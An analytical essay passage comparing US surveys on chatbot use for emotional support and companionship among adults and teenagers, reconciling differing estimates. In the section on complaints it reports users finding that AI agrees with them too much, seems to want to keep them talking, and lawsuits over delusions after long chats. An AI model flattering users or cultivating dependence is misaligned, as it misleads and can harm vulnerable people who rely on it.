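Emotional support and companionship are the least common uses on the list, and both figures are far below the 27% of internet users that Rainie and Husser reported under a broader definition. Young adults are more likely than older adults to use chatbots at all, and among users they are also the most likely to seek emotional support. Dividing each age group's 2026 figure for emotional support by its share of chatbot users gives about 30% of users under 30 (20/66), 21% of those aged 30 to 49, and roughly 10% of those over 50.

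Pew also asked users whether chatbots help or hurt them in five ways. The table combines "a lot" and "a little".

| Effect on the user's own | Helps | Neither | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| Knowledge ("how informed you are") | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| Creativity | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Happiness | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| Relationships with other people | 13% | 72% | 15% |

Most users evidently see chatbots as practical tools that have little effect on their personal lives. Only a fifth use them for emotional support, so it would be surprising if many more had noticed an effect on their happiness or relationships. The table doesn't show how people who seek support feel about it, because it combines their answers with those of people who only look things up or write reports. Only 36% of users enjoy using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, while a quarter enjoy it not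 too much or not at all.

### How much use has grown since 2024

Pew's figure for adults who have used a chatbot rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in early 2026. Pew changed the question in two ways between the surveys, one that raises the figure and one that lowers it, so the 16-point difference may not match the actual rise in use.

The 2024 question, "Have you ever used", covers anyone who tried ChatGPT even once. Some of those people would presumably answer no to the 2026 question, "Do you ever use". The new wording should therefore give a lower figure for the same behaviour, so the true rise could be larger than 16 points. Guskin and Schreier did not make this distinction when they wrote that 49% "have used" chatbots before.

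The other change could have inflated the rise. In 2024, Pew asked the question only of people who had heard of chatbots and counted the other 28% of adults as non-users. A few of them may have used a chatbot without recognising the term. But to account for the whole 16-point rise, 57% of the people who said they had heard nothing at all about chatbots like ChatGPT would have had to be users already. That is hardly believable, so most of the growth must be real.

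Wider awareness explains part of it. The share of adults who had heard of chatbots rose from 72% to 87%. If we assume that nobody uses a chatbot without having heard of one, then

2024: 33% = 72% aware × 46% of those aware

2026: 49% = 87% aware × 56% of those aware

If the share of aware people who use chatbots had stayed at 46%, overall use would have reached only 40%. Roughly 7 points of the 16-point increase in use therefore correspond to wider awareness, and 9 to greater use among people who know about chatbots. This split is approximate because it ignores the change in wording from "have used" to "use".

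Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) repeated the new question in June 2026 and got 51%. The 2-point increase since February may be chance, because the two surveys' combined margin of error is √(1.6² + 1.8²), or about 2.4 points.

### Why half of adults stay away

Pew asked the people who use no chatbot how far each of five reasons applied to them.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
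|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Lack of interest is the most common reason for not using chatbots, but it explains little because people can be uninterested for many reasons. Some may see nothing in their lives that a chatbot would improve, which would fit Davis's finding that usefulness matters more than ease of use. Others may object to chatbots on principle. Pew's list had no item for worries about jobs or the environment, for example, so people who avoid chatbots for those reasons may well have ticked "not interested".

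Privacy is a more specific reason for not using chatbots, though it may not distinguish non-users from users. In the same survey, 71% of all adults said that the increased use of AI will make their personal information less secure. Only 51% of adults are non-users, so at least 20% of adults, or two in five chatbot users, share this concern and use chatbots anyway. Pew did not ask users how much the other reasons on the list bothered them. Many may also distrust a chatbot's accuracy but find its answers useful enough to be worth checking.

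Very few people said they avoid chatbots for fear of being judged. This is consistent with the evidence that students hide their use of AI out of shame, because fear of judgment can lead people to keep quiet about using a chatbot without stopping them from using it.

Few non-users expect to start using chatbots. Only 5% said they were extremely or very likely to use one in the next 12 months, and 16% said somewhat likely. Another 12% were not sure, and 67% thought it unlikely, including 40% who said "not at all likely". Use grew by 16 points in 18 months, or nearly 11 points a year. To keep up that pace, about 21% of today's non-users would have to start within a year, which is the same as the share who said they were at least somewhat likely to. If only the 5% started, use would rise by less than 3 points.

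These answers, however, are a weak basis for predicting who will use chatbots. Even Davis's participants, who had spent an hour with a system, predicted their later use of it poorly, and many of Pew's non-users have presumably never tried a chatbot. Some may also use one without setting out to, since companies keep adding chatbots to products people already have.

### Whether chatbots help or hurt people who seek support

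In June, Pew asked all respondents whether chatbots "do more to help or hurt" people who seek support from them for loneliness, depression or stress. Each cell below gives the shares who said hurt, help and not sure, in that order, from *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). Nearly everyone else said that chatbots neither help nor hurt.

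| Group | Loneliness | Depression | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 39 / 19 / 27 | 36 / 17 / 33 | 29 / 22 / 31 |
| Ages 18–29 | 49 / 23 / 15 | 41 / 23 / 20 | 32 / 30 / 21 |
| Ages 30–49 | 40 / 23 / 25 | 36 / 20 / 30 | 28 / 25 / 29 |
| Ages 50–64 | 36 / 19 / 29 | 34 / 15 / 35 | 29 / 20 / 32 |
| Ages 65+ | 32 / 11 / 40 | 32 / 8 / 46 | 27 / 13 / 44 |
| White | 43 / 16 / 28 | 39 / 14 / 34 | 31 / 19 / 33 |
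| Hispanic | 35 / 23 / 26 | 31 / 22 / 32 | 28 / 26 / 28 |
| Black | 30 / 21 / 34 | 25 / 16 / 40 | 21 / 23 / 36 |
| Asian | 25 / 37 / 22 | 26 / 30 / 27 | 21 / 34 / 25 |

Twice as many adults think chatbots hurt lonely people as think they help, though fewer than half think they hurt. When asked about stress, adults most often answered "not sure." Half of the respondents use no chatbot, and only about one adult in ten uses one for emotional support, so most of these opinions come from people who have not used a chatbot this way. These opinions may change quickly as people try chatbots or hear more about them.

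Asian adults were the only group in which clearly more people said that chatbots help lonely people than that they hurt them. The figures represent only Asian adults who speak English. Across the four ethnic groups, opinion follows use. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*, report the share of each group that uses chatbots for emotional support:

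| Group | Use chatbots for emotional support | Help minus hurt, loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | −27 |
| Hispanic | 13% | −12 |
| Black | 15% | −9 |
| Asian | 17% | +12 |

Using chatbots for support may not be what makes some ethnic groups think better of them. Asian adults are also more optimistic about AI in general, which could explain both their use and their opinion. With only four ethnic groups, the match between use and opinion could easily be a coincidence. The age groups show no such pattern. Adults under 30 use chatbots for support the most, but their balance on loneliness is −26, about the same as that of White adults, who use them for support much less than the other ethnic groups.

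### Opinions of one's own chatbot and of AI

People view AI's effect on society much more negatively than chatbots' effect on themselves. Among chatbot users surveyed by Pew Research Center, 43% said chatbots help their creativity and 22% said chatbots hurt it. But in Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 16% of all adults expected AI to improve people's ability to think creatively and 53% expected AI to make it worse. Most chatbot users saw no effect on their own relationships, and about equal shares said chatbots help and hurt them. Yet 50% of all adults thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% thought it would make them better.

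The questions in each pair differ in whose life they concern, who answers them and what period they cover. Users answer one about the present, and everybody, including people who avoid chatbots, answers the other about the future. "AI" is also a much wider subject than chatbots. When Pew asked in February what type of AI first came to mind, only 29% named chatbots. Others mentioned robots and science fiction, images and videos, search engines or scams. An answer about AI and society may therefore reflect worries unrelated to conversation. In June, for instance, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, as McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

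Two questions in the February survey allow a cleaner comparison. Pew asked the same people, in nearly the same words, about AI's impact over the next 20 years on society and on "you, personally". For society, 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one. For themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%. People were only somewhat more hopeful about their own lives than about society, so much of the larger gap between opinions of one's own chatbot and opinions of AI probably comes from other differences between the questions.

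Worry about AI has not stopped people from using chatbots. The share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, and only 9% are now more excited than concerned. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 39% to 55% between 2024 and 2026, while chatbot use rose from 55% to 66%.

Pew Research Center found that 60% of adults who are more excited than concerned about AI use chatbots for health information, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned than excited. But the concerned group is 52% of all adults, so it still makes up about a third of the people who use chatbots this way (0.52 × 0.21 / 0.34 = 0.32, where 0.34 is the share of all adults who do). A poll showing that most people are worried about AI is therefore weak evidence of how many of them would turn to a chatbot with a personal problem.

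### Why young adults use chatbots for support but think they hurt lonely people

In February, Pew found that one in five adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support. In June, it found that 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots do more to hurt than help lonely people. Neither report breaks down opinions on loneliness by whether people use chatbots for support, so anywhere from none to all of the young adults who use them this way could hold that view.

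The comparison with older adults is easier to explain, because much of it comes down to how many people have an opinion. On loneliness, 15% of adults under 30 were not sure, compared with 40% of those aged 65 and over. Leaving these people out gives

ages 18–29: 49 / (100 − 15) = 58% say "hurt"

ages 65+: 32 / (100 − 40) = 53% say "hurt"

The gap shrinks from 17 points to about 5. Young adults are also more likely to say "help" (27% compared with 18%). Among people who chose either "help" or "hurt", 74% of the oldest group said "hurt", compared with 68% of those under 30. In February, 66% of young adults had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20% of people over 65. Young people are therefore more likely to have made up their minds about chatbots for the lonely, rather than being uniquely hostile to them. We can't tell which way the undecided older adults would go if they knew more.

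General pessimism about AI may well lower young adults' opinion of every use of it, but it can't fully explain why those who have an opinion are much more likely to say "hurt" than "help". Adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%) and themselves (37%), and McClain and Park found that for the first time a majority of them are more concerned than excited. Yet on stress, the same young adults were almost evenly divided, with 32% saying "hurt" and 30% "help". Pessimism about AI also doesn't always carry over to these questions. Women are more negative than men about AI's effect on society and on themselves, but Kikuchi and colleagues found modest or no differences by gender in June.

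Young adults seem to object specifically to using chatbots for loneliness. Among adults under 30, the share who said "hurt" was 17 points higher for loneliness than for stress, compared with only 5 points higher among those over 65. A chatbot that helps someone calm down before an exam does not replace anybody, whereas one that keeps a lonely person company might take the place of friends. This distinction would also help reconcile young adults' opinions with their behaviour, since 20% use chatbots for "emotional support or advice" but only 7% for companionship. Many of them may be seeking something closer to stress relief, on which their opinions are evenly divided, than to relief from loneliness, for which they think chatbots are harmful. Pew did not ask what kind of support they sought, so this is a guess, but I find it a more plausible explanation than general gloom.

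People may also judge a chatbot's effect on strangers more harshly than its effect on themselves. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a May survey in which 496 US adults said how chatbots had affected their own loneliness. About 10% said it was better, 5% said it was worse and 45% saw no change, while 40% had never used a chatbot. Pew found the reverse when it asked about other people, with "hurt" outnumbering "help" by two to one. But Verasight's question covered everyone who had ever used a chatbot, including people who were not lonely. Pew asked about people who seek support for loneliness, for whom both the benefits and the harms could be larger. The Verasight sample was also small, and the firm recruited some of its panel through online targeting rather than at random.

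Young adults might instead have seen the harm for themselves. If many had, they would probably report more damage to their own relationships than older users do, but Gottfried and colleagues found that answers to that question differed little by age. Creativity was the exception, with 20% of adults under 30 saying chatbots hurt theirs, about as many as the 25% who said chatbots help. Young adults could still have watched a friend withdraw, or read about a widely reported case in which a chatbot user came to harm. Pew did not ask where people's opinions came from. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask the same young adults what they use chatbots for, how this has affected them, and what they think it does to other people.

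## The Elon University survey of people who use AI for social and emotional purposes

Pew's February 2026 survey found that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship. Three months later, an Elon University survey classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". Most of the gap comes from Elon's definition, which includes people who talk to AI only for fun. The Elon survey is more useful for what it reports about its 1,000 respondents' experience, because it asked in much more detail than Pew did what they get from AI, how attached they are to it and what bothers them.

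### How Elon arrived at 27%

Between May 18 and 22, 2026, YouGov interviewed 4,268 online adults from its opt-in panel and kept 4,031 of them as a matched sample. It asked how often they used AI chatbots and what they had used AI for in the past six months. People qualified if they used chatbots at least a few times a year and had used AI for at least one of seven purposes. The 1,000 who qualified were 25% of the matched sample, or 27% after weighting.

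Respondents qualified if they used AI for any one of the purposes, including amusement. Multiplying each purpose's share of the 1,000 respondents by 0.27 gives its share of all adult internet users, which can be compared with the nearest item in Pew's survey. Nearly all US adults are online, so the difference between internet users and all adults hardly affects the comparison.

| Purpose in the past six months | Share of the 1,000 | Share of adult internet users | Nearest Pew item, share of all adults |
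|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement or entertainment | 66% | 17.8% | Fun or entertainment, 25% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10.3% | Emotional support or advice, 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 8.6% | Emotional support or advice, 10% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 7.8% | None |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% | 5.4% | Companionship, 4% |
| Roleplaying scenarios they might face | 17% | 4.6% | None |
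| Romantic chat | 9% | 2.4% | None |

The two surveys have similar figures for companionship. Sampling error on the 20% alone means the 5.4% could be from about 4.6% to 6.2%. Pew's figure for entertainment, 25% of adults, is almost as large as Elon's total for all seven purposes, so Pew would have found at least as many "companion users" as Elon if it had used a similar rule.

The close match on companionship depends on which of Elon's questions one uses. Later in the survey, 23% of respondents said they used AI when "feeling lonely or depressed", and 38% agreed that "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". These answers correspond to 6% and 10% of adult internet users. Neither question specified a time period, and people's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the second figure.

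The published tables do not show how many people qualified through amusement alone. It can't be more than 62%, because 38% had asked for personal advice. Among respondents who used chatbots only a few times a year, the shares for the other six purposes add up to 56%, so at least 44% of this small group must have qualified through amusement alone. The age pattern also suggests that amusement contributes a lot to the total. Elon's share of companion users was 36% at ages 18 to 29, 38% at 30 to 49, 17% at 50 to 64 and 14% at 65 and over. Pew's figures for entertainment follow a similar pattern, but its figures for emotional support fall steadily with age.

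Rainie acknowledges in the introduction to the survey report that some respondents "may be fooling around with language models for the novelty of it". A news release from Elon University (2026) nevertheless described the 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, although the screening questions did not ask whether the interactions were significant. Newsday described the respondents as people who "regularly" used AI for emotional and social queries, but a single use in six months was enough to qualify for the survey.

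A rule this broad could also admit many careless respondents, because anyone who ticks every box qualifies. If 3% of the matched sample had done so, they would make up 11% of those who qualified (3/27), enough to account for everyone who reported romantic chat. But when Rainie and Husser asked which chatbots people had used, fewer than 0.5% chose Doubao, a Chinese chatbot that few Americans have reason to use, so hardly anyone can have ticked the whole list. People who tick a few boxes at random would be harder to detect.

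### What respondents get from AI

Most respondents valued AI's advice and support, but they were divided on whether it understands or cares about them. The table combines "strongly" and "somewhat" answers. The other respondents were neutral or had no opinion.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives me good advice | 71% | 8% |
| AI gives me the support I need | 59% | 19% |
| AI validates my feelings | 55% | 19% |
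| Talking to AI helps me feel better when I'm stressed or upset | 51% | 30% |
| AI understands me as a person | 43% | 32% |
| AI understands me better than most people | 39% | 40% |
| AI cares about my well-being | 36% | 35% |

All seven statements are favourable to AI, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, probably raises every figure in the "agree" column. It should affect the differences between statements less. Nearly twice as many people agreed that AI gives good advice as agreed that it cares about them, and many evidently feel supported by AI without believing that it cares.

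Respondents also rated how helpful they found AI on particular subjects. For learning, 82% called it very or moderately helpful, compared with 50% for their mental health and 39% for problems in romantic or sexual relationships. Part of this difference arises because many people never raise the more personal subjects. Leaving out those who don't talk to AI about a subject gives

learning: 82 / (100 − 3) = 85%

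mental health: 50 / (100 − 26) = 68%

romantic or sexual relationships: 39 / (100 − 37) = 62%

Respondents found AI less useful for relationships than for learning, but most of those who asked it for help with a relationship found it at least moderately useful.

After using AI, 77% of respondents felt better often or sometimes, and 16% felt worse. Most said they never (58%) or rarely (25%) felt judged. This seems to be a large part of the appeal for the 39% who tell AI things they would not tell other people. Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which ran the survey, published some of their explanations in *From the 2026 survey* (2026). People wrote about miscarriages, debts, addiction, sexuality and things they had done and were not proud of. Some secrets were lighter. One person asked how to hide from a landlord that they had flushed wipes down the toilet, and another sings to AI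 but would never sing to anyone else.

Not being judged can also mean that nobody steps in. One respondent with bipolar disorder told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but hid them from family, to avoid causing worry, and from a therapist, for fear of being forced into hospital. Another said they could vent suicidal feelings to AI "without fear of judgment or action". Such a person could truthfully report that AI gives them the support they need while the people best placed to help don't know they are suicidal. Answers about satisfaction therefore can't establish whether the support is good for someone in serious trouble.

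### How many call AI a friend

Rainie and Husser asked the same 1,000 people about friendship in three ways, and the results differ by a factor of 2.5.

| Question or statement | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "How would you describe your relationship with AI?" | "Somewhat like a friend or confidante" | 17% |
| "Do you consider AI to be a friend?" | Yes | 31% |
| "I think of my interactions with AI as a kind of friendship" | Agree | 42% |

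The question with the lowest result also let respondents describe AI as "just a tool", which 45% chose, or as mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, which 38% chose. Someone who would answer yes to the plain question about friendship could easily choose the middle description here. The statement with the highest result uses a weaker phrase, "a kind of friendship" rather than "a friend", and it also invites agreement. Elon's publicity used the 31%, sometimes rounding it up to "a third". The three results are equivalent to about 5%, 8% and 11% of all adult internet users.

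When asked directly whether AI was a friend, 53% said it was not and 15% said it was "more complicated than that". The written answers in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026), a companion page with the same title, vary widely. One respondent called AI "my only real buddy that won't betray me". Another compared it to Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, and thought people should give it orders and nothing more. A third respondent enjoyed feeling understood but missed being able to give anything back, which they saw as a very important part of real relationships. Answering was optional and the centre chose which replies to publish, so they show the range of views but not how common each one is.

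Most respondents (59%) still preferred to have a conversation with friends or family, while 11% preferred AI and 27% valued both about equally. However, the question didn't specify a topic, and a person's preference may depend on the topic.

The answers varied a good deal with how many close relationships people had:

| Close relationships | Share of the 1,000 | Consider AI a friend | Would rather talk to AI | Would rather talk to friends or family |
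|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 24% | 44% | 23% | 43% |
| 3 to 5 | 41% | 31% | 10% | 60% |
| 6 or more | 35% | 23% | 4% | 70% |

Respondents with no more than two close relationships made up a quarter of the sample but about half of those who would rather talk to AI (0.24 × 23 / 11 = 0.50). People may turn to AI because they have few friends, or they may have let friendships lapse since they started using it, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which. Even in the group with the fewest close relationships, nearly twice as many preferred friends or family as preferred AI.

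If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of respondents would miss it a lot, 40% would miss it a bit and 36% would not miss it at all. The 24% are about 6% of adult internet users, close to the 5% who used AI for companionship when lonely, but the tables do not show how much the two groups overlap. When given a more emotional statement, that they would feel "a personal loss" without AI, 38% agreed and 44% disagreed. Among daily chatbot users, 44% would miss the conversations a lot, compared with 6% of those who used chatbots a few times a year.

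### Complaints about AI

The survey asked whether AI "ever" seems to do any of the following, and respondents could choose as many as applied.

| "Does AI ever seem to..." | Share |
|---|---|
| Agree with you too much | 35% |
| Want to keep you talking with it | 27% |
| Be more reliable or supportive than your friends or family | 20% |
| Make you feel less in touch with reality | 15% |
| Make you feel lonely | 7% |
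| Discourage you from talking with other people | 6% |
| Hurt your feelings | 4% |
| None of the above | 38% |

The item about being more reliable than friends or family is closer to a compliment than a complaint, and some of the 62% who chose at least one item may have chosen only that one. Since 20% chose it, at least 42% must have had a complaint.

Sycophancy was the most common complaint, at 35%. In Anthropic's interviews, only 10.8% of Claude users raised it as a concern. The two groups used different products, but the difference in method probably matters more. Anthropic's participants had to think of sycophancy themselves, whereas Elon put it on a list and counted anyone who had noticed it even once. The 35% is therefore better read as the share who have noticed AI agreeing too much than as the share who worry about it. The complaint was more common among adults under 45 (40%) than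 among older respondents (23%), and among daily chatbot users (39%) than among those who used chatbots a few times a year (23%), who have fewer chances to notice it.

Having AI validate their feelings can please one person and annoy another. Rainie and Husser count "validates my feelings", which 55% agreed with, among the ways people feel understood. One woman wrote that ChatGPT validates her feelings about arguments with her boyfriend, which she never discusses with friends. The sympathetic responses she gets are presumably based only on her side of the story. Another respondent found AI useful for talking through ideas but constantly had to tell it to stop validating personal feelings. Noticing the flattery doesn't necessarily put people off. Someone isolated by poor health wrote that AI "is just telling me what I want to hear" but relied on it for their social needs anyway.

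The other two common complaints are harder to interpret. Respondents might have felt that a chatbot wanted to keep them talking because it ended every reply by offering more help, or because it pleaded with them not to leave. Feeling "less in touch with reality" might mean losing track of time or something close to a delusion. Newsday reports that families have sued OpenAI and Google over users who developed delusional ideas or harmed themselves or others after long chats, and that both companies deny responsibility. The 15% who reported feeling less in touch with reality make up 4% of adult internet users, but the survey does not show how many of them had a serious problem.

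One in five respondents had used AI to assess whether their use of it was healthy or dependent. This suggests some concern about dependence, but asking an agent that agrees too much is not a reliable way to assess it.

### Privacy and expectations of loneliness

Many respondents confide in AI without much trust that their conversations are private. Only 31% trusted this completely or quite a lot, 26% somewhat, and 39% a little or not at all. Yet 73% agreed that they are open and honest when they chat with AI. Since 39% and 73% add up to 112%, at least 12% of respondents were open and honest with AI despite having little or no trust that their chats were private.

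Frequent chatbot users were more likely to trust that their conversations were private. Among daily users, 47% trusted this completely or quite a lot, compared with 8% of those who used chatbots a few times a year. Trust may lead people to use AI more, which would fit what Sun and colleagues found among users of companion apps in China. Alternatively, people may come to trust a product after using it without trouble. Some respondents were well aware of the privacy risk, including one who pointed out that police had used people's chats as evidence against them. Several others refused to say what they tell AI, and one replied, "None of your business. At all."

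Respondents were also gloomy about AI's effect on society. More than half (57%) expected it to increase social isolation and loneliness (22% definitely, 35% probably), and only 13% thought it would not. A similar share (58%) expected people to form meaningful friendships with AI. These forecasts are compatible, since AI friendships could be a response to loneliness, a cause of it or both. The forecast of loneliness seems to have little to do with people's own experience. Daily users were only slightly more likely to share it than the least frequent users (57% versus 52%), and only 7% of respondents said that AI ever made them feel lonely themselves.

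### Elon's poll on human connection and purpose

Elon ran a separate poll from May 14 to 18, just before the companion survey. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports the answers of 1,505 US adults, 1,163 of whom used language models. Of all the adults surveyed, 69% thought AI would weaken the bonds between people (33% "a lot" and 36% "somewhat").

Elon University's *Elon survey finds most Americans believe human purpose is in peril* (2026) takes its title and main result from a question that made people choose between two statements. Of those surveyed, 64% chose the statement that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, and 36% chose the statement that AI will help us find greater purpose by freeing us from most routine tasks. The statements assume different changes, since losing most tasks is a much bigger change than losing the routine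 ones, and a person could believe both. There was apparently no middle answer, since the two shares add up to 100%.

The same poll also asked respondents how confident they were that people would keep their motivation and purpose as AI advances, and 46% were not confident while 15% were. Pessimists still outnumbered optimists by three to one, but they were no longer a majority. The other 39% were somewhere in between, and the forced choice in the other question must have pushed some of them towards the pessimistic statement.

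As in Pew's surveys, people thought better of AI's effect on themselves than of its effect on others. Of all adults, 55% were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically. But 42% of language model users said AI had improved their own critical thinking, and only 8% said it had made it worse. Similarly, 18% said it had improved their social skills, and 9% said it had made them worse. These self-assessments may be too generous, because 39% of users also said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt lazy at least some of the time when using it. Some users (22%) had also felt manipulated.

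### Why one poll finds 65% using AI and another 49%

Rainie and Anderson report that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week. Pew had found three months earlier that 49% use chatbots at all. The 16-point difference is especially surprising because a question limited to one week should give a lower figure than one with no time limit.

Both figures are shares of all adults, so the base does not explain the difference. The poll interviewed extra people from some groups, and language model users made up 77% of the interviews (1,163 of 1,505), but the published figure is weighted and lower.

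Two other surveys make the picture more confusing:

| Survey | Question covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | Chatbots, no time limit | 49% of adults |
| Verasight, September 2025 | Asking a chatbot a question in the past month | 59% of adults |
| Rainie and Husser, May 2026 | Chatbots, at least a few times a week | About 35% of adult internet users |
| Rainie and Anderson, May 2026 | Language models, in the past week | 65% of adults |

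The second row comes from Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025). Rainie and Husser do not publish the 35%, but it follows from their tables. Daily chatbot users made up 36% of the companion users, and 66% of all daily chatbot users qualified as companion users. So

daily users = 0.27 × 0.36 / 0.66 = 15% of adult internet users

The same calculation gives 20% for people who use chatbots a few times a week, for a combined 35%. Adding less frequent users brings the total to about 56%, somewhat above Pew's 49%. But Pew found more daily users (24%), so YouGov's panel does not seem to overrepresent heavy chatbot users.

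Pew found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, and Rainie and Anderson found that 43% had used it in the past week. The gap between Pew's 49% and Elon's 65% therefore comes mainly from people who reported using some other model but not ChatGPT, who made up 5% in Pew's survey (49 − 44) and 22% in Elon's (65 − 43). Google has built Gemini into its search engine and phones, Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows, and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram. Someone who came across one of these while doing something else might tick its name on a list of products but answer no when asked whether they "ever use" a chatbot. Elon reported figures for each product, with Gemini at 38%, so it probably used such a list. Differences between the samples may also have contributed.

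Rainie and Anderson report growth from 52% in early 2025 to 65%, but this comparison is uncertain for a similar reason. The earlier report, *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), describes the 52% as adults who "now use" language models and does not mention a week. If that question had no time limit, use has grown by more than 13 points.

The disagreement also affects how far the 27% can be trusted. In the poll on purpose, 52% of language model users used them for entertainment, which is about 34% of all adults (0.52 × 0.65). That is more than the companion survey found for all seven purposes together. For rehearsing personal encounters through roleplay, the same calculation gives 16% of adults, compared with about 5% of adult internet users in the companion survey. Elon got these very different estimates of the same activities from two surveys in the same month. The figure for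 companionship probably depends less on how a poll defines AI use, because people who barely notice that they are using a chatbot are unlikely to turn to it when they feel lonely.

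## Teenagers and young adults and why estimates of AI companion use differ

Estimates for teenagers differ even more than those for adults. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a report for the US non-profit Common Sense Media, Robb and Mann found that 72% of US teenagers said in spring 2025 that they had used AI companions. That autumn, only 12% told Pew that they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The two surveys agree more closely on emotional support, since Robb and Mann also asked about it and also got 12%.

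### What counted as an AI companion

The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 for Robb and Mann between April 30 and May 14, 2025. Respondents first read a definition of AI companions as "like digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It contrasted them with assistants that mainly answer questions or do tasks, and gave four examples of what people can do with a companion:

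- chat about their day, their interests or anything on their mind
- talk through feelings, or get another perspective on something difficult
- create a companion with a particular personality
- role-play with characters from shows, games or books

The definition named Character.AI and Replika, and "could also include using sites like ChatGPT or Claude as companions". It excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants "that just answer questions".

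The survey then asked, "How often do you interact with AI companions?" The 72% includes everyone who gave an answer other than "never." Of all respondents, 13% used companions daily and 52% used them at least a few times a month. The remaining 20% of respondents who counted as users had used them less often, perhaps only once.

Robb and Mann acknowledge that some respondents may have counted ordinary use, such as asking ChatGPT for help with homework, despite the definition. Their results suggest that many did, or at least counted exchanges with little social content. When asked later how they used or viewed AI companions, 46% of respondents chose "as a tool or program", and only 33% chose any of the five social uses: practising conversation (18%), emotional or mental health support (12%), role-play (12%), friendship (9%) and romance or flirting (8%). Since 72% had "used AI companions", at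 least 39% of respondents, or more than half of those users, named no social use.

The sample is less likely to explain the high figure. About a third of the respondents (341) came from an opt-in panel, and opt-in samples are especially error-prone for young people. But 758 respondents said they had used companions, so even if all 341 opt-in members said so, at least 417 of the 719 probability-panel members did too. That is 58% without weighting, still far above 12%.

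Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions, and it backs legislation to ban them for minors. In *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the press release for the report, the organization's founder, James Steyer, describes a generation that is "replacing human connection with machines". The survey gives little evidence that this describes most teenagers. Among those who had used companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI, and 6% spent more time with AI.

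### How the estimates compare

Several other surveys cover the same ground with different questions:

- Pew surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, and their parents, in September and October 2025. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, report the results.
- Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children and teenagers aged 9 to 17, surveyed in March 2026. The organisation calls it a census, but it is a sample survey drawn from a probability panel of parents.
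- The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in late 2025. The results are in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026).
- The polling company Gallup worked with the same lab on a survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which Gault (2026) describes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.
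- Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

The last column of the table converts each result to a share of everyone in the age group. For the Digital Wellness Lab's result, the conversion uses Pew's finding that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots.

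| Survey | Who | What the question covered | Published result | Share of the age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" (any answer except never) | 72% | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Using or viewing AI companions in any of five social ways | 33% | 33% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Using or viewing them "for emotional or mental health support" | 12% | 12% |
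| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Ever used chatbots to have casual conversations | 16% | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Ever used chatbots to get emotional support or advice | 12% | 12% |
| Bickham and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Often or almost always use chatbots to "socialize (e.g., interact for companionship)" | 31% of chatbot users | About 20% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US, 9–17 | "How often do you use AI for...?" discussing feelings or personal problems (any answer except never) | 37% of AI users | 32% |
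| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US, 9–17 | The same, for practising conversations or social skills | 40% of AI users | 34% |
| Gallup | 16 countries, 15–22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% | 33% |
| Young Life | 11 countries, adolescents and young adults | Have an AI companion | Over a third | Over a third |

Robb and Mann's 72% for AI companion use is higher than Pew's 64% for any chatbot use, even though Pew asked some months later. The combined margin of error of the two surveys is √(4.2² + 3.3²), or 5.3 points, so the 8-point difference is probably not due to chance. Unless Pew missed many users, some of Robb and Mann's respondents must have counted as companion use things that other teenagers would not call using a chatbot.

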